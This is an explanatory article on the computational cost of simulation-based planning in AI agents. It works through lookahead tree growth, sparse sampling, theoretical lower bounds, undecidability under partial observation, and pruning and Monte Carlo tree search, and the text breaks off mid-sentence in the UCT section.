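# Resource budgets for simulation and planning in AI agents

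## How an agent plans by simulating its actions

In model-based planning, an AI agent predicts what each option would lead to before choosing one. An agent here is any program that acts on its surroundings step after step in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot controller, a chess engine or a language model that operates a web browser. It plans with a world model, which is anything that predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action. For example, a chess engine works through the possible replies to a move before playing it. A reactive agent, by contrast, goes straight from what it observes to an action.

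Simulation lets an agent make some of its mistakes without causing harm. It also takes computation, and the method doesn't limit how much. The agent could always consider one more action, or simulate an action's consequences one step further, so somebody has to decide when it should stop.

### States, actions and rewards

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do to change it. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that restores a computer network after a cyberattack. The state has six yes-or-no entries, which record whether the agent has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. All six start at "no". The agent's actions include disconnecting an infected server and copying its hard drive, and an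 effective action changes at least one entry to "yes". The agent cannot see the entries directly, so it has to infer them from logs and security alerts.

A reward is a number that scores a single step, and a cost is a negative reward. In the network case, the cost of an action is the time it takes, which ranges from a few seconds for isolating a machine to about half an hour for scanning and reconfiguring the affected systems. The agent looks for the sequence of actions with the smallest total cost.

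Adding up rewards works when a task has an end. For tasks that run on indefinitely, planners usually apply a discount factor, written γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The total, called the return, is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The discounted sum stays finite even if the rewards never stop, because it cannot exceed the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ.

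The value of a state can also be written as the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. An agent can therefore stop simulating early and use an estimate, called the leaf value, of the discounted rewards that would come after the last simulated state.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The simplest kind is greedy: it takes whatever scores best right now.

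### Why the best-looking step can be the wrong one

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model reasoning step by step behaves much like a greedy policy, because it picks the next action that looks most plausible. The team tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts connecting entities. They constructed traps, which were first moves that scored well immediately but led to a bad part of the graph. Step-by-step reasoning chose these moves 55.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for FLARE, the team's planner. FLARE simulates three steps ahead, takes only the next action, and then simulates again.

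Agents seldom repaired these early errors. After its first wrong move, the step-by-step agent recovered in 5.4% of cases, compared with 29.7% with FLARE. When the researchers forced a correct first action, the methods they compared performed equally well, and when they forced the agent into the trap, every method failed. Considering more options without simulating their consequences did not help at the first step. Beam search, which tracks several of the best-looking partial paths, fell into the first trap 71.9% of the time.

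The graph experiments suit a planner unusually well because the agent knows exactly where each link leads and every graph contains a path to the answer. Even so, FLARE failed to recover from about 70% of first errors. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, FLARE raised the success rate of a standard reason-then-act agent from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to think before acting reached 77.4% without a search tree. Training can apparently give an agent much of the same foresight in advance, at least for tasks that resemble the training ones.

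### One planning cycle

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that simulates candidate actions on every page before choosing one. A language model first proposes actions, and a second prompt removes those not worth simulating. In the paper's example, three candidates remain: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. For each one, the language model writes a short description of how the page would change, imagines a follow-up action, and describes its result. A scoring prompt then gives each imagined sequence 1.0 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong, and the agent averages several of these scores. "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it and repeats the process on the page that actually loads.

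Each call to the world model is one simulated step, the basic unit of planning work. A rollout is one simulated sequence of actions and predicted states, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps ahead that the planner simulates. All the rollouts that start from the current state form the lookahead tree. How much the tree branches depends on the action count, k, the number of actions the planner considers at each simulated state, and on the sample width, C, the number of random outcomes it simulates for each action. WebDreamer's worked example has k = 3 at the first step and H = 2.

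WebDreamer executes only the first action of its best rollout, then plans again. Engineers call this scheme model predictive control. It lets the agent use a new observation after each action to correct the simulation's errors, but it requires a new round of planning for every action. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), the planner for simulated robots instead carries out all five steps of its plan before planning again, so it plans a fifth as often.

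Acting also lets an agent check its predictions. Gao and colleagues' network-repair agent predicts which security alerts should follow its action and compares them with the alerts that arrive. If they differ greatly, it revises its guess about the attacker's tactics. The comparison improved recovery times only modestly. The team suggests this may be because most of the test incidents needed only about five actions.

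Instead of simulating its options with a world model, an agent could try them for real and back out of the bad ones. This works on a test site that researchers can reset. On the VisualWebArena benchmark, Gu and colleagues measured success rates of 26.2% for real exploration, 23.6% for simulation with WebDreamer and 17.6% for a reactive agent, which does neither. But real exploration took 749 seconds per task on the benchmark's classified-ads site, compared with 184 for simulation and 68 for the reactive agent. It also usually isn't possible on a live website, because nobody can reset the site after the agent has submitted an order.

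### Three kinds of world model

The price of a simulated step depends almost entirely on what does the predicting.

An exact simulator applies written rules. The rules of chess describe the game completely, but a physics engine is exact only with respect to its own equations, which approximate the real world. Each step takes little compute. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid robot with very simple collision shapes, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes 150,000 per second for a robot hand on a single A100 graphics processor. The second figure comes from running 16,384 copies of the hand in parallel, so each copy advances only about nine steps per second. A planner that compares thousands of rollouts benefits fully from this parallelism, but one that needs a single long rollout does not, because each step has to wait for the one before.

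A language model can now write the simulation's rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model turns the description of a game or a website into a program. The planner then runs the program, which gives the same answer every time, so the language model is needed only once, to write the program.

When no one can write down the rules, a neural network can learn them from recordings. Maes and colleagues trained a small network with 15 million parameters that compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action will change the list. To push a block into place, their planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the best 30, draws 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. Each sequence has five steps, so the planner simulates up to 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 steps per plan, which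 takes it under a second.

*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cuts this further with a network that predicts the end state of a whole action sequence in one call, without computing the states in between. Scoring a five-step candidate then takes one simulated step instead of five. The planner also starts its search from an informed first guess. It takes 10.88 milliseconds per plan, compared with about 730 for the Maes team's model on the same hardware, and succeeds in 96.5% of trials, compared with 82.4%.

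Networks that generate video are at the other extreme. Planning a single step ahead with Cosmos, a large video model, takes up to several minutes per control update, according to *WorldPlanner* (2025). The output can also be awkward to use. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 163 learned world models and found only six with an interface that let a program query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. With the others, a planner may have to work out from the picture whether a cup is still upright.

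The third kind of world model is a language model that predicts text, such as the next web page, the output of a command or a customer's reply. It needs no hand-written rules and often no special training, so it is the usual choice for office and software work, where the relevant knowledge is broad and hard to write down. It is also slow, and it needs more computation the more text it reads and writes, so many systems have it describe only what changes. A web page can be thousands of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and a click may change only a few lines of it.

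Gao's agent compares three candidate actions by running three rollouts for each, continuing every rollout until the network has recovered. It takes about 20 minutes on one A100 to produce a plan of five actions. If each rollout is as long as the remaining plan, the agent simulates 9 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 135 steps. A rough estimate is therefore nine seconds per step, including the time the model spends proposing actions. Learned models of either kind, network or language model, can also be wrong, and their errors accumulate over a rollout.

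### What planning costs and what actions cost

Planning uses tokens, processor time and electricity, while the actions an agent then takes use other resources, such as money, stock or the patience of users. A planner can use little of one kind and waste the other. For example, a limit on tokens does not stop an agent from placing an expensive order.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*. They gave an agent tasks that required outside tools, set a budget of 50 units per task, and drew the price of each tool at random between 5 and 50 units per call. Before each call, their planner, INTENT, simulates the rest of the task as though every call will succeed. It then divides each price by the estimated chance of success to allow for retries, so a 10-unit call with a 50% chance of success counts as 20 units. If the total exceeds the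 remaining budget, INTENT blocks the call and the agent has to reconsider.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, INTENT cut average spending on tools from 102.1 units to 24.9 but raised token use to 1.70 times its former level. This comparison somewhat overstates INTENT's benefit, because the original agent wasn't given the tool prices. Giving it the prices alone cut spending to 43.4 units and nearly halved its token use, though it still went over budget on about a third of the tasks. INTENT never went over budget, and it solved 63.8% of the tasks, against 30.9% for the agent given only the prices. The tool prices were invented and have no exchange rate with tokens, so the results can't show whether the savings on tools exceeded the cost of the extra planning.

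### A running example

Suppose an agent maintains a web service that has become slow. It has six possible operations: restart the servers, roll back the latest release, add a server, clear the cache, switch to the standby database, or wait and collect more logs. Each has an uncertain result. A restart, for example, might fix the fault, change nothing, or log out every customer, so the agent samples three outcomes for each operation, using a language model as its world model. Real systems come close to this. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes an agent that generates several recovery actions and chooses among them by expected recovery time, partly to filter out actions that the language model has made up.

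| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Action count (k) | 6 |
| Sample width (C) | 3 |
| Tokens per simulated step | 2,000 |
| Assumed price | $1 per million tokens |
| Cost per simulated step | $0.002 |

Looking one step ahead takes 6 × 3 = 18 simulated steps, which use 36,000 tokens and cost only 3.6 cents. The delay may matter more. At nine seconds per step, as in the estimate for Gao's agent, running the 18 steps in sequence would take 162 seconds while customers wait. Running them in parallel would help, but each further step of lookahead multiplies the work. These figures exclude the costs of the actions themselves, such as rent for an added server or sales lost when a restart logs customers out.

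Four more terms describe how an operator controls such an agent. A planning budget is the most computation the planner may use, measured in simulated steps, tokens, seconds or money. An admission policy is a rule that accepts, shrinks, delays or refuses a simulation before it starts. A hard limit is a limit that software enforces and the agent cannot change. A validity check is a test that a simulated result must pass before the agent acts on it. For example, if a language model predicts that switching a live shop to its standby database will go well, that prediction must pass the check before the agent makes the switch.

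## How horizon, actions and samples multiply the work

A one-step lookahead in the running example ends in 18 predicted states, three for each of the six operations. To look a second step ahead, the agent has to try all six operations three times from each of those states, which adds 18 × 18 = 324 simulated steps. A third step adds 18 × 324 = 5,832 more. The layer at depth d therefore contains (kC)^d simulated steps, and the full lookahead tree contains

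N = kC + (kC)² + … + (kC)^H

simulated steps. When kC is above 1, the sum equals kC × ((kC)^H − 1) / (kC − 1).

| Horizon (H) | Simulated steps | Tokens | Cost | Time if run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 36,000 | $0.04 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 342 | 684,000 | $0.68 | 51 minutes |
| 3 | 6,174 | 12 million | $12 | 15 hours |
| 4 | 111,150 | 222 million | $222 | 12 days |
| 5 | 2,000,718 | 4 billion | $4,001 | 208 days |

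Five steps of lookahead would cost about $4,000 per decision, and the customers would wait seven months for it. Parallel hardware shortens the wait, because the steps within one layer don't depend on each other. With unlimited hardware, five layers at nine seconds each would take 45 seconds. But the bill would stay the same, and the agent would need to make 1.9 million calls to the world model at once, because the last layer contains 94% of the tree.

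Parallel simulation can also run out of memory. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. Several of these run commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer. The median sandbox peaked at about 0.8 GB of memory, but some reached 28 GB while compiling and testing code. If an agent used sandboxes like these as its world model, running the 324 steps of the second layer at once would take about 260 GB if each sandbox peaked at the median, and 9 TB if each reached 28 GB.

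### Which parameter hurts most

The horizon increases the work most, because it is the exponent. The five-step tree takes 2.0 million simulated steps. Adding one action (k = 7) raises the total to 4.3 million, adding one sample instead (C = 4) raises it to 8.3 million, and adding one step of lookahead instead raises it to 36 million.

Actions and samples appear in the formula only as the product kC, so doubling either has the same effect. Here, an extra sample adds more work than an extra action because going from 3 samples to 4 is a larger relative increase than going from 6 actions to 7. The effect grows with the horizon, so doubling the action count doubles the work at H = 1 but multiplies it by 31 at H = 5.

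The number of possible actions may have no natural limit. A language model that calls a tool writes the arguments as free text, so "add a server" can stand for thousands of different commands. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason why INTENT, their budget planner, simulates a single rollout instead of using tree search. A five-step rollout takes five simulated steps, compared with two million for the tree, but it follows only one possible future.

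Other designers keep the branches and shorten the horizon. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe language agents that, like WebDreamer, simulate only one or a few steps of each candidate action. One of them, WMA, performed about as well as tree-search agents at a much lower cost. Planners can also skip or share parts of the tree, which changes the count without changing the horizon.

### The sparse sampling algorithm

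A restart could leave the web service in any of millions of slightly different states, and a tree with three samples per operation (C = 3) includes only three of them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a planner can still choose well from a random sample of outcomes, and that the sample size it needs does not depend on how many states exist. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the planning problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

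Their algorithm needs a world model that accepts any state and action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state. It has a main routine and two functions, EstimateQ and EstimateV, that call each other:

1. The main routine receives the current state, the discount factor, the largest possible reward and the error ε that the user will tolerate. From these it computes H and C.
2. It calls EstimateQ on the current state with H steps to go. EstimateQ estimates, for each action, the return the agent would get by taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards.
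3. If no steps remain, EstimateQ returns zero for every action. The leaf value is therefore zero.
4. Otherwise, EstimateQ queries the world model C times for each action and keeps the predicted states.
5. It calls EstimateV on every predicted state, with one step fewer to go. For each action, it averages the C answers, multiplies the average by γ and adds the immediate reward.
6. EstimateV calls EstimateQ on the state it received and returns the largest number in the list, because the agent would take the best action there.
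7. Once EstimateQ has finished at the top of the tree, the main routine returns the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a restart has an immediate reward of −1 and the three sampled outcomes have estimated values of 10 (fault fixed), 4 (nothing changed) and −2 (every customer logged out). Their average is 4, so with γ = 0.9 the estimate for restarting is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. The agent estimates the other five operations the same way and picks the one with the highest estimate.

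Each call to EstimateQ triggers kC calls to EstimateV, and each of those triggers another EstimateQ one level down. This produces the (kC)^H growth.

The small sample works because the algorithm needs only the average value of the outcomes, not their full distribution. The accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples and the spread of the values. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country as for a city.

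### What the theorem guarantees

Kearns and colleagues' theorem covers every Markov decision process with k actions and rewards no larger than Rmax in size. From any state, an agent that uses the algorithm for each decision gets an expected return within ε of the best possible. The running time is O((kC)^H), meaning at most a constant multiple of (kC)^H, with these settings:

- Vmax = Rmax / (1 − γ), the largest possible return
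- λ = ε(1 − γ)² / 4, the error the proof allows in each average
- H = log(λ / Vmax) / log γ, rounded up
- C = (Vmax / λ)² × (2H ln(kH × Vmax² / λ²) + ln(Rmax / λ))

Sparse sampling's running time does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. Older methods compute a value for every state, so their running time grows with the number of states and they cannot handle problems with infinitely many.

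The settings give an enormous bound even for a small problem. With γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1, a tolerated error of 0.1 and two actions, Vmax is 10 and λ is 0.00025, which gives H = 101 and C ≈ 8.6 × 10¹². The bound (kC)^H is then about 10^1337 simulated steps for one decision.

Most of this comes from the demand for accuracy. Errors can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 as they add up over the levels of the tree, and by another factor of 10 over the agent's successive decisions, so each average must be much more accurate than the final answer. An error of 0.00025 on values of up to 10 is one part in 40,000. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reaching that accuracy takes about 40,000² = 1.6 billion samples. The proof also requires every average in the tree to be accurate at the same time, which multiplies the sample size by about 5,400.

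These numbers are too large to use in practice because the guarantee has to hold for every possible problem, including ones built to mislead the planner, and because the proof adds up worst cases that rarely occur together. Kearns and colleagues also analyze a version that samples less at deeper levels. Its running time is the square root of the original's, which here is still about 10^668 steps. For practical use, they suggest increasing C and H together until the available computation runs out. The running example, with C = 3 and a horizon of two or three, is a setting of that sort, and the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the quality of its decisions.

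### Why a cleverer planner cannot always escape

Kearns and colleagues also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general for a planner that can only query a simulator. Their proof uses a binary tree. The agent can go left or right at each state, and after H moves it reaches one of 2^H leaves. Only one state, a leaf chosen at random, gives a reward. No query reveals where the reward is until the planner happens to hit that leaf, so it needs on the order of 2^H queries.

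The horizon in this proof is the depth at which discounting shrinks the reward to the tolerated error. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is about 22 moves, which gives roughly 4 million queries. This is much less than 10^1337, and Kearns and colleagues left open how much of the gap a better algorithm or a better proof could close. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) describes the exponential dependence on the horizon as tight in the worst case, though its planner avoids this dependence under extra conditions by sharing sampled states between branches.

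Every move in the binary tree leads to exactly one next state, so the lower bound holds even when C = 1. With k actions, the corresponding bound grows as k^H, which is 7,776 for six actions and five steps.

The tree is hard to search because it contains no hints, but real problems usually contain some. For example, a half-finished repair may already make the website a little faster, and an experienced engineer can often tell a promising state from a hopeless one. It is reasonable to hope that a planner with good hints could avoid the exponential search.

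Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) tested this hope mathematically in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. They gave the planner features, a list of d numbers describing each state and action. A fixed weighted sum of these features equals the true value of every action under optimal play. The planner doesn't know the d weights, but a modest number of simulations seems like enough to work them out.

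It isn't enough in general. The team proved that any planner with a small guaranteed error needs, in the worst case, exponentially many queries in either d or H, whichever gives the smaller number. In their construction, one action is best everywhere and gives an immediate reward. There are exponentially many other actions, and their feature vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so trying one action reveals very little about the rest. The rewards at the end of the episode also contain information about the best action, but they are random and the difference to detect is exponentially small. The planner must therefore either try a large share of the actions or repeat the noisy measurement an enormous number of times.

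This proof needs a huge set of actions, but Weisz, Szepesvári and György found in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) that the problem stays exponentially hard even if the number of actions grows only as the smaller of the square root of H and the fourth root of d. Splitting each action into a series of yes-or-no choices doesn't avoid this, because the planner would then need new features for the partly chosen actions.

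If the number of actions is fixed, the planner TensorPlan can work with a number of queries polynomial in the horizon H and the feature dimension d, provided the features represent the value of states. For features that represent the value of actions, the proof requires that each action in a given state always lead to the same next state.

A bound that grows polynomially can still be very large. The TensorPlan bound contains the term (dH/δ)^k, where δ is the tolerated error. With ten features, a horizon of five, an error of 0.1 and the running example's six actions, that term is 500⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, compared with 2 million steps for the plain tree. The result matters for long horizons, where an exponential eventually overtakes any polynomial, but it is of little use to an agent that looks five steps ahead.

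Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári point to earlier algorithms that need only polynomially many queries, rather than exponentially many, if the features fit the value of every policy, not only the best one. This is a demanding condition because the features must accurately describe even very poor policies. In practice, a good scoring function can greatly reduce the computation needed for planning on a particular task, but its accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

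### Planning without a last step

All the counts so far assume a finite H. A horizon is unbounded if neither the task nor the planner sets a last step. A task may have no terminal state. For example, a web service is supposed to run indefinitely, so another operation is always possible. The task's states may also form loops, as when restarting the servers helps for an hour and the agent restarts them again when the slowdown returns. If the task has no discount factor, a repair after a thousand restarts counts as much as a repair now, so later outcomes never become small enough to ignore. If the code also sets no depth limit, a planner that expands the tree one branch at a time can follow a loop forever and never return its first action.

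Planning can still be possible with an unbounded horizon. If the agent can see the true state and the states fit in a list, the planner can store one value for each state and recognize when it has returned to an earlier state. An algorithm can then compute, in time polynomial in the size of the list, the highest achievable probability of ever reaching a goal.

Planning is harder when the agent can't see the true state and receives only noisy observations, such as logs and alerts. The standard model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that the basic planning question is undecidable over an infinite or indefinite horizon. No program, however long it runs, can determine for every such problem whether a plan exists whose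 chance of success exceeds a given threshold.

Without discounting, even a rough estimate of the best plan's chance of success can't always be computed. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that no algorithm can always distinguish a problem in which the best plan succeeds more than two-thirds of the time from one in which every plan succeeds less than one-third of the time.

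An agent that can't see the state has to plan with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Every observation changes these probabilities, and they may never return to exactly the same values, so the planner may have to consider infinitely many beliefs. It can keep testing longer plans, and each better plan it finds shows that a success rate at least that high is possible. But there is no general test for whether a still longer plan would do much better.

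A finite horizon makes the problem decidable. Planning for a fixed number of steps under partial observation is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with polynomial memory, though the known algorithms may take exponential time. With a discount factor instead, the exact threshold question stays undecidable, but an algorithm can approximate the best return to any desired precision because distant rewards contribute almost nothing.

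Undecidability also concerns the whole class of problems, and some large subclasses are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the success probability whenever the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. In these problems, an agent that learns the true state never loses track of it afterwards. An engineer looking for a single unknown fault may be in this position if the fault doesn't change by itself and everything else about the system is visible. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is fast.

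### What deployed agents add

The size of the tree is the number of simulated steps needed for one decision, and an agent that replans after each action repeats that work every time. If the web-service agent needs ten operations to end an incident and looks three steps ahead each time, it uses 61,740 simulated steps and spends about $123. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári note that in an infinite-horizon problem, where the task never ends, a planner can send infinitely many queries to its simulator even if each planning call has a strict limit. The agent therefore needs a limit on the whole task as well as on each decision.

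Replanning adds noticeably to the number of model calls even with the shortest horizon. The one-step planner in *Beyond State Consistency (2026)* makes K + 2 calls to a language model at every real step: one to propose K candidate actions, K to simulate them and one to choose among them. With K = 5, that is seven calls, compared with one for an ordinary reason-then-act agent.

#### Scenarios and random seeds

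An operator may want to know whether a plan works in both heavy and light traffic, or whether a good result was luck. Testing four traffic levels with five random seeds each requires 20 trees, which raises the two-step lookahead from 342 simulated steps to 6,840.

Taking more samples inside the tree multiplies the work at every level, while building separate trees multiplies it only once. With a horizon of three, a tree with one sample per operation has 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 steps, so three separate trees take 774. One tree with three samples per operation takes 6,174. However, in a single-sample tree the planner chooses later actions as if chance outcomes were known in advance, so it will tend to overrate risky plans.

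#### Histories that the model reads again

The running example assumes 2,000 tokens for every simulated step. That is too low if the language model has to reprocess all the earlier steps before predicting the next one. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a five-step rollout then takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 30,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

*Agentic Context Management (2026)* gives the general formula for conversations. If each turn adds t tokens and the agent sends the entire history every time, n turns use t × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens, which grows with the square of n. With 500 tokens per turn, this is about 6 times as many input tokens as with a history capped at 4,000 tokens after 100 turns, and about 13 times as many after 200.

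Rereading increases the token count by a larger factor in a full tree than in a single rollout, because almost all of a tree's steps are at the deepest level, where the histories are longest. In the five-step example, the factor is 4.9, close to the horizon, and the price of one decision rises from $4,000 to nearly $20,000.

Logs from real operations also add tokens to every simulated step. Suppose each real operation produces 500 tokens of logs, and the agent includes all the logs so far in each simulated step. With two-step lookahead, the agent simulates 342 steps per operation. Over an incident with ten operations, the logs add 342 × 500 × 55 = 9.4 million tokens, where 55 is 1 + 2 + … + 10 because the logs grow with each operation. Without the logs, the planner would have used 6.8 million tokens.

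A cache can avoid much of this by reusing the model's earlier processing of unchanged text. Chang and colleagues found that up to 99% of the input came from the cache in applications that only add text at the end, but 1% or less in some that rearrange their context at each turn. The branches of a lookahead tree start with the same history, so they should suit a cache well if the planner leaves that history unchanged. An agent can also replace the full history with a short record of each step. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model? (2026)* describes an agent that stores only the tool's name, the sub-goal and a brief summary of the result, so its prompt grows slowly. But a summary can omit a detail needed for a later prediction.

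Token use is also hard to forecast. According to *TokenCast (2026)*, it can differ by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same task, partly because a long early output enlarges the input of every later call. A budget based on the average run could therefore be far too small for some runs.

#### Simulated agents that plan

Simulations take the most computation when they contain other agents that make their own plans. Suppose another team runs an automatic scaler that adds and removes servers, and the scaler makes each choice by looking one step ahead, which takes 18 simulated steps. To predict the scaler's behavior faithfully, the web-service agent has to run those 18 steps inside each of its own. Its two-step tree grows from 342 steps to 342 × 19 = 6,498, slightly more than it would need to look three steps ahead without simulating the scaler's planning. If the scaler looks two steps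 ahead, the total is 117,306.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings (2011)* studies this situation with a game in which two agents each face two doors, with a tiger behind one. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the other, and loses 1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random, so each agent benefits from predicting what the other will do, which it does by solving the other's planning problem.

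At a horizon of one, modeling the other agent's plans gained nothing over treating that agent as random noise. It began to help at a horizon of two and helped more at three, where the planning agent could predict that the other agent would listen with a probability of about 97%, compared with 80% under the noise model. In this game at least, the modeling helped only at horizons where the tree had already started to grow.

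The other agent may also be modeling the first one, which adds another level of nesting. If an agent considers M possible models of its counterpart at each of ℓ levels, it faces on the order of M^ℓ planning problems, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments (2017)*. Five models at each of three levels give about 125 problems. The nesting has to end at some level, usually one where the planner assumes the agent acts at random.

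Nesting can take much less computation if both agents see the full state and the states fit in a list. *Interactive POMDP Lite (2013)* describes a method that solves each level once, stores the resulting policy and looks it up from the level above. The computation grows linearly with the number of levels but quadratically with the number of states, so the method suits a small grid world. A language model that simulates customers or rival companies has no such list of states, so it would have to run the inner planning each time.

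These factors multiply one another. A two-step lookahead in the running example costs 68 cents. With ten decisions, 20 variations of each and a scaler that looks one step ahead, it takes 1.3 million simulated steps and costs about $2,600, even if the model rereads no history.

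## Search methods that visit less of the tree

A full lookahead tree explores every branch equally. In the running example, the agent simulates as many steps after a pointless restart as after a successful rollback. To avoid this waste, some search methods skip branches that provably cannot affect the decision, some sample promising branches more often, and others consider fewer actions or let branches share predicted states. The savings can be very large, but each method depends on some favorable feature of the problem.

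### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning is a method for games in which two players alternate and one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a chess program has established that move A is worth at least 3 points, however the opponent answers. It then finds a reply to move B that holds B to 1 point. The opponent could always choose that reply, so B is worth at most 1, and the program can skip all the other replies to B. The program carries two bounds down the tree. Alpha is the score the first player is already sure of getting, and beta is the score the opponent is already sure of holding that player to. The program chooses a move exactly as good as the one from a full search.

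Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore calculated in 1975 how much pruning can save. If every position has b moves and the depth d is even, a program that always tries the best move first evaluates 2b^(d/2) − 1 leaves. With 35 moves, a common estimate for chess, and a depth of 4, that is 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449 of the full tree's 35⁴ = 1,500,625 leaves. Pruning halves the exponent in this best case, so the program can search about twice as deep for the same work. The number of leaves still grows exponentially, reaching about 3 million at depth 8.

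With the worst move ordering, the program prunes nothing and evaluates all 1.5 million leaves. Perfect ordering would require already knowing the best move in every position, which would make the search unnecessary. Real programs guess the order from shallower searches, so they prune some of the tree, but less than perfect ordering would allow.

Pruning is harder when an action has several possible outcomes, because the action's value is their average and one bad outcome doesn't settle it. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search*, describe an older method, Star1, that keeps a lower and an upper bound on this average. In their example, an action has three equally likely outcomes worth between −10 and 10, and its exact value matters only if it lies between 4 and 5. If the first outcome is worth 2, the average must lie between (2 − 10 − 10)/3 = −6 and (2 +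 10 + 10)/3 ≈ 7.3, so the search continues. If the second outcome were worth −1, the average could be at most (2 − 1 + 10)/3 ≈ 3.7, which is below 4, and the planner could skip the third.

Lanctot and colleagues combined Star1 with sparse sampling, so their planner samples a few outcomes for each action and prunes among those. Pruning doesn't change the computed value for the same samples and depth. Across four games of chance, the planner consistently beat classic methods that consider every outcome, given equal search time. Similar bounds work without an opponent, so the web-service agent could use them too. But the planner needs limits on every value in advance. If an outage could cost anything from nothing to a million dollars, one or two sampled outcomes will seldom rule out an action.

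### Monte Carlo tree search and UCT

Monte Carlo tree search proves nothing about a branch. It runs one rollout after another and uses the results so far to decide where the next rollout should go. Each rollout has four stages:

1. From the current state, the planner follows the tree it has already built, choosing an action at each state.
2. When it reaches a state outside the tree, it adds that state.
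3. It estimates the value of the new state, either by continuing with a simple policy or by using a leaf value.
4. It adds the result to the running average of every state along the path.

Most of the method's behavior depends on how the planner chooses actions in stage 1. The best-known rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. At each state, UCT takes the action a with the highest score

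X̄ₐ + √(2 ln N / nₐ)

Here X̄ₐ is the average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the rollouts that took action a from this state, nₐ is the number of those rollouts, and N is the number of all rollouts through the state. The square root is a bonus for actions the planner has seldom tried. Suppose the web-service agent has run 100 rollouts. Restarting averaged 0.6 over 50 of them, and rolling back averaged 0.5 over 10. The scores are 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03 for restarting and 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46 for rolling back, so of these two actions the planner tries rolling back next.

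A planner that stops after n rollouts of at most H steps each uses at most nH simulated steps. A thousand rollouts of five steps each would use 5,000 simulated steps and cost $10, compared with $4,001 for the full tree. Whether 1,000 rollouts are enough for a good decision depends on the tree.

UCT eventually visits every branch, so it finds the best one if the rollouts continue forever. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which this takes extremely long. At each state, the planner can leave and collect a reward or continue. In a five-step version, leaving immediately gives a reward of 0.8, the later exits give 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and never leaving gives 1. Until a rollout reaches the end, continuing looks worse than leaving immediately.

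The bonus is meant to correct such mistakes, but its formula was derived for returns that all follow the same fixed distribution. In a tree, the distribution changes as the planner changes its choices further down. The score can therefore be lower than the action's true value, and UCT then explores too little.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found and repaired an oversight in the original proof. The 2007 paper had given a figure of 10^156,837 rollouts at depth 20 for a variant of UCT with a larger bonus, in which √N replaces 2 ln N. The corrected formula says nothing remarkable about that variant at depth 20, but the numbers become astronomical from about depth 30. Orseau and Munos also extended the result to the selection rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Their formulas give these minimum numbers of rollouts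 before the planner first reaches the best leaf:

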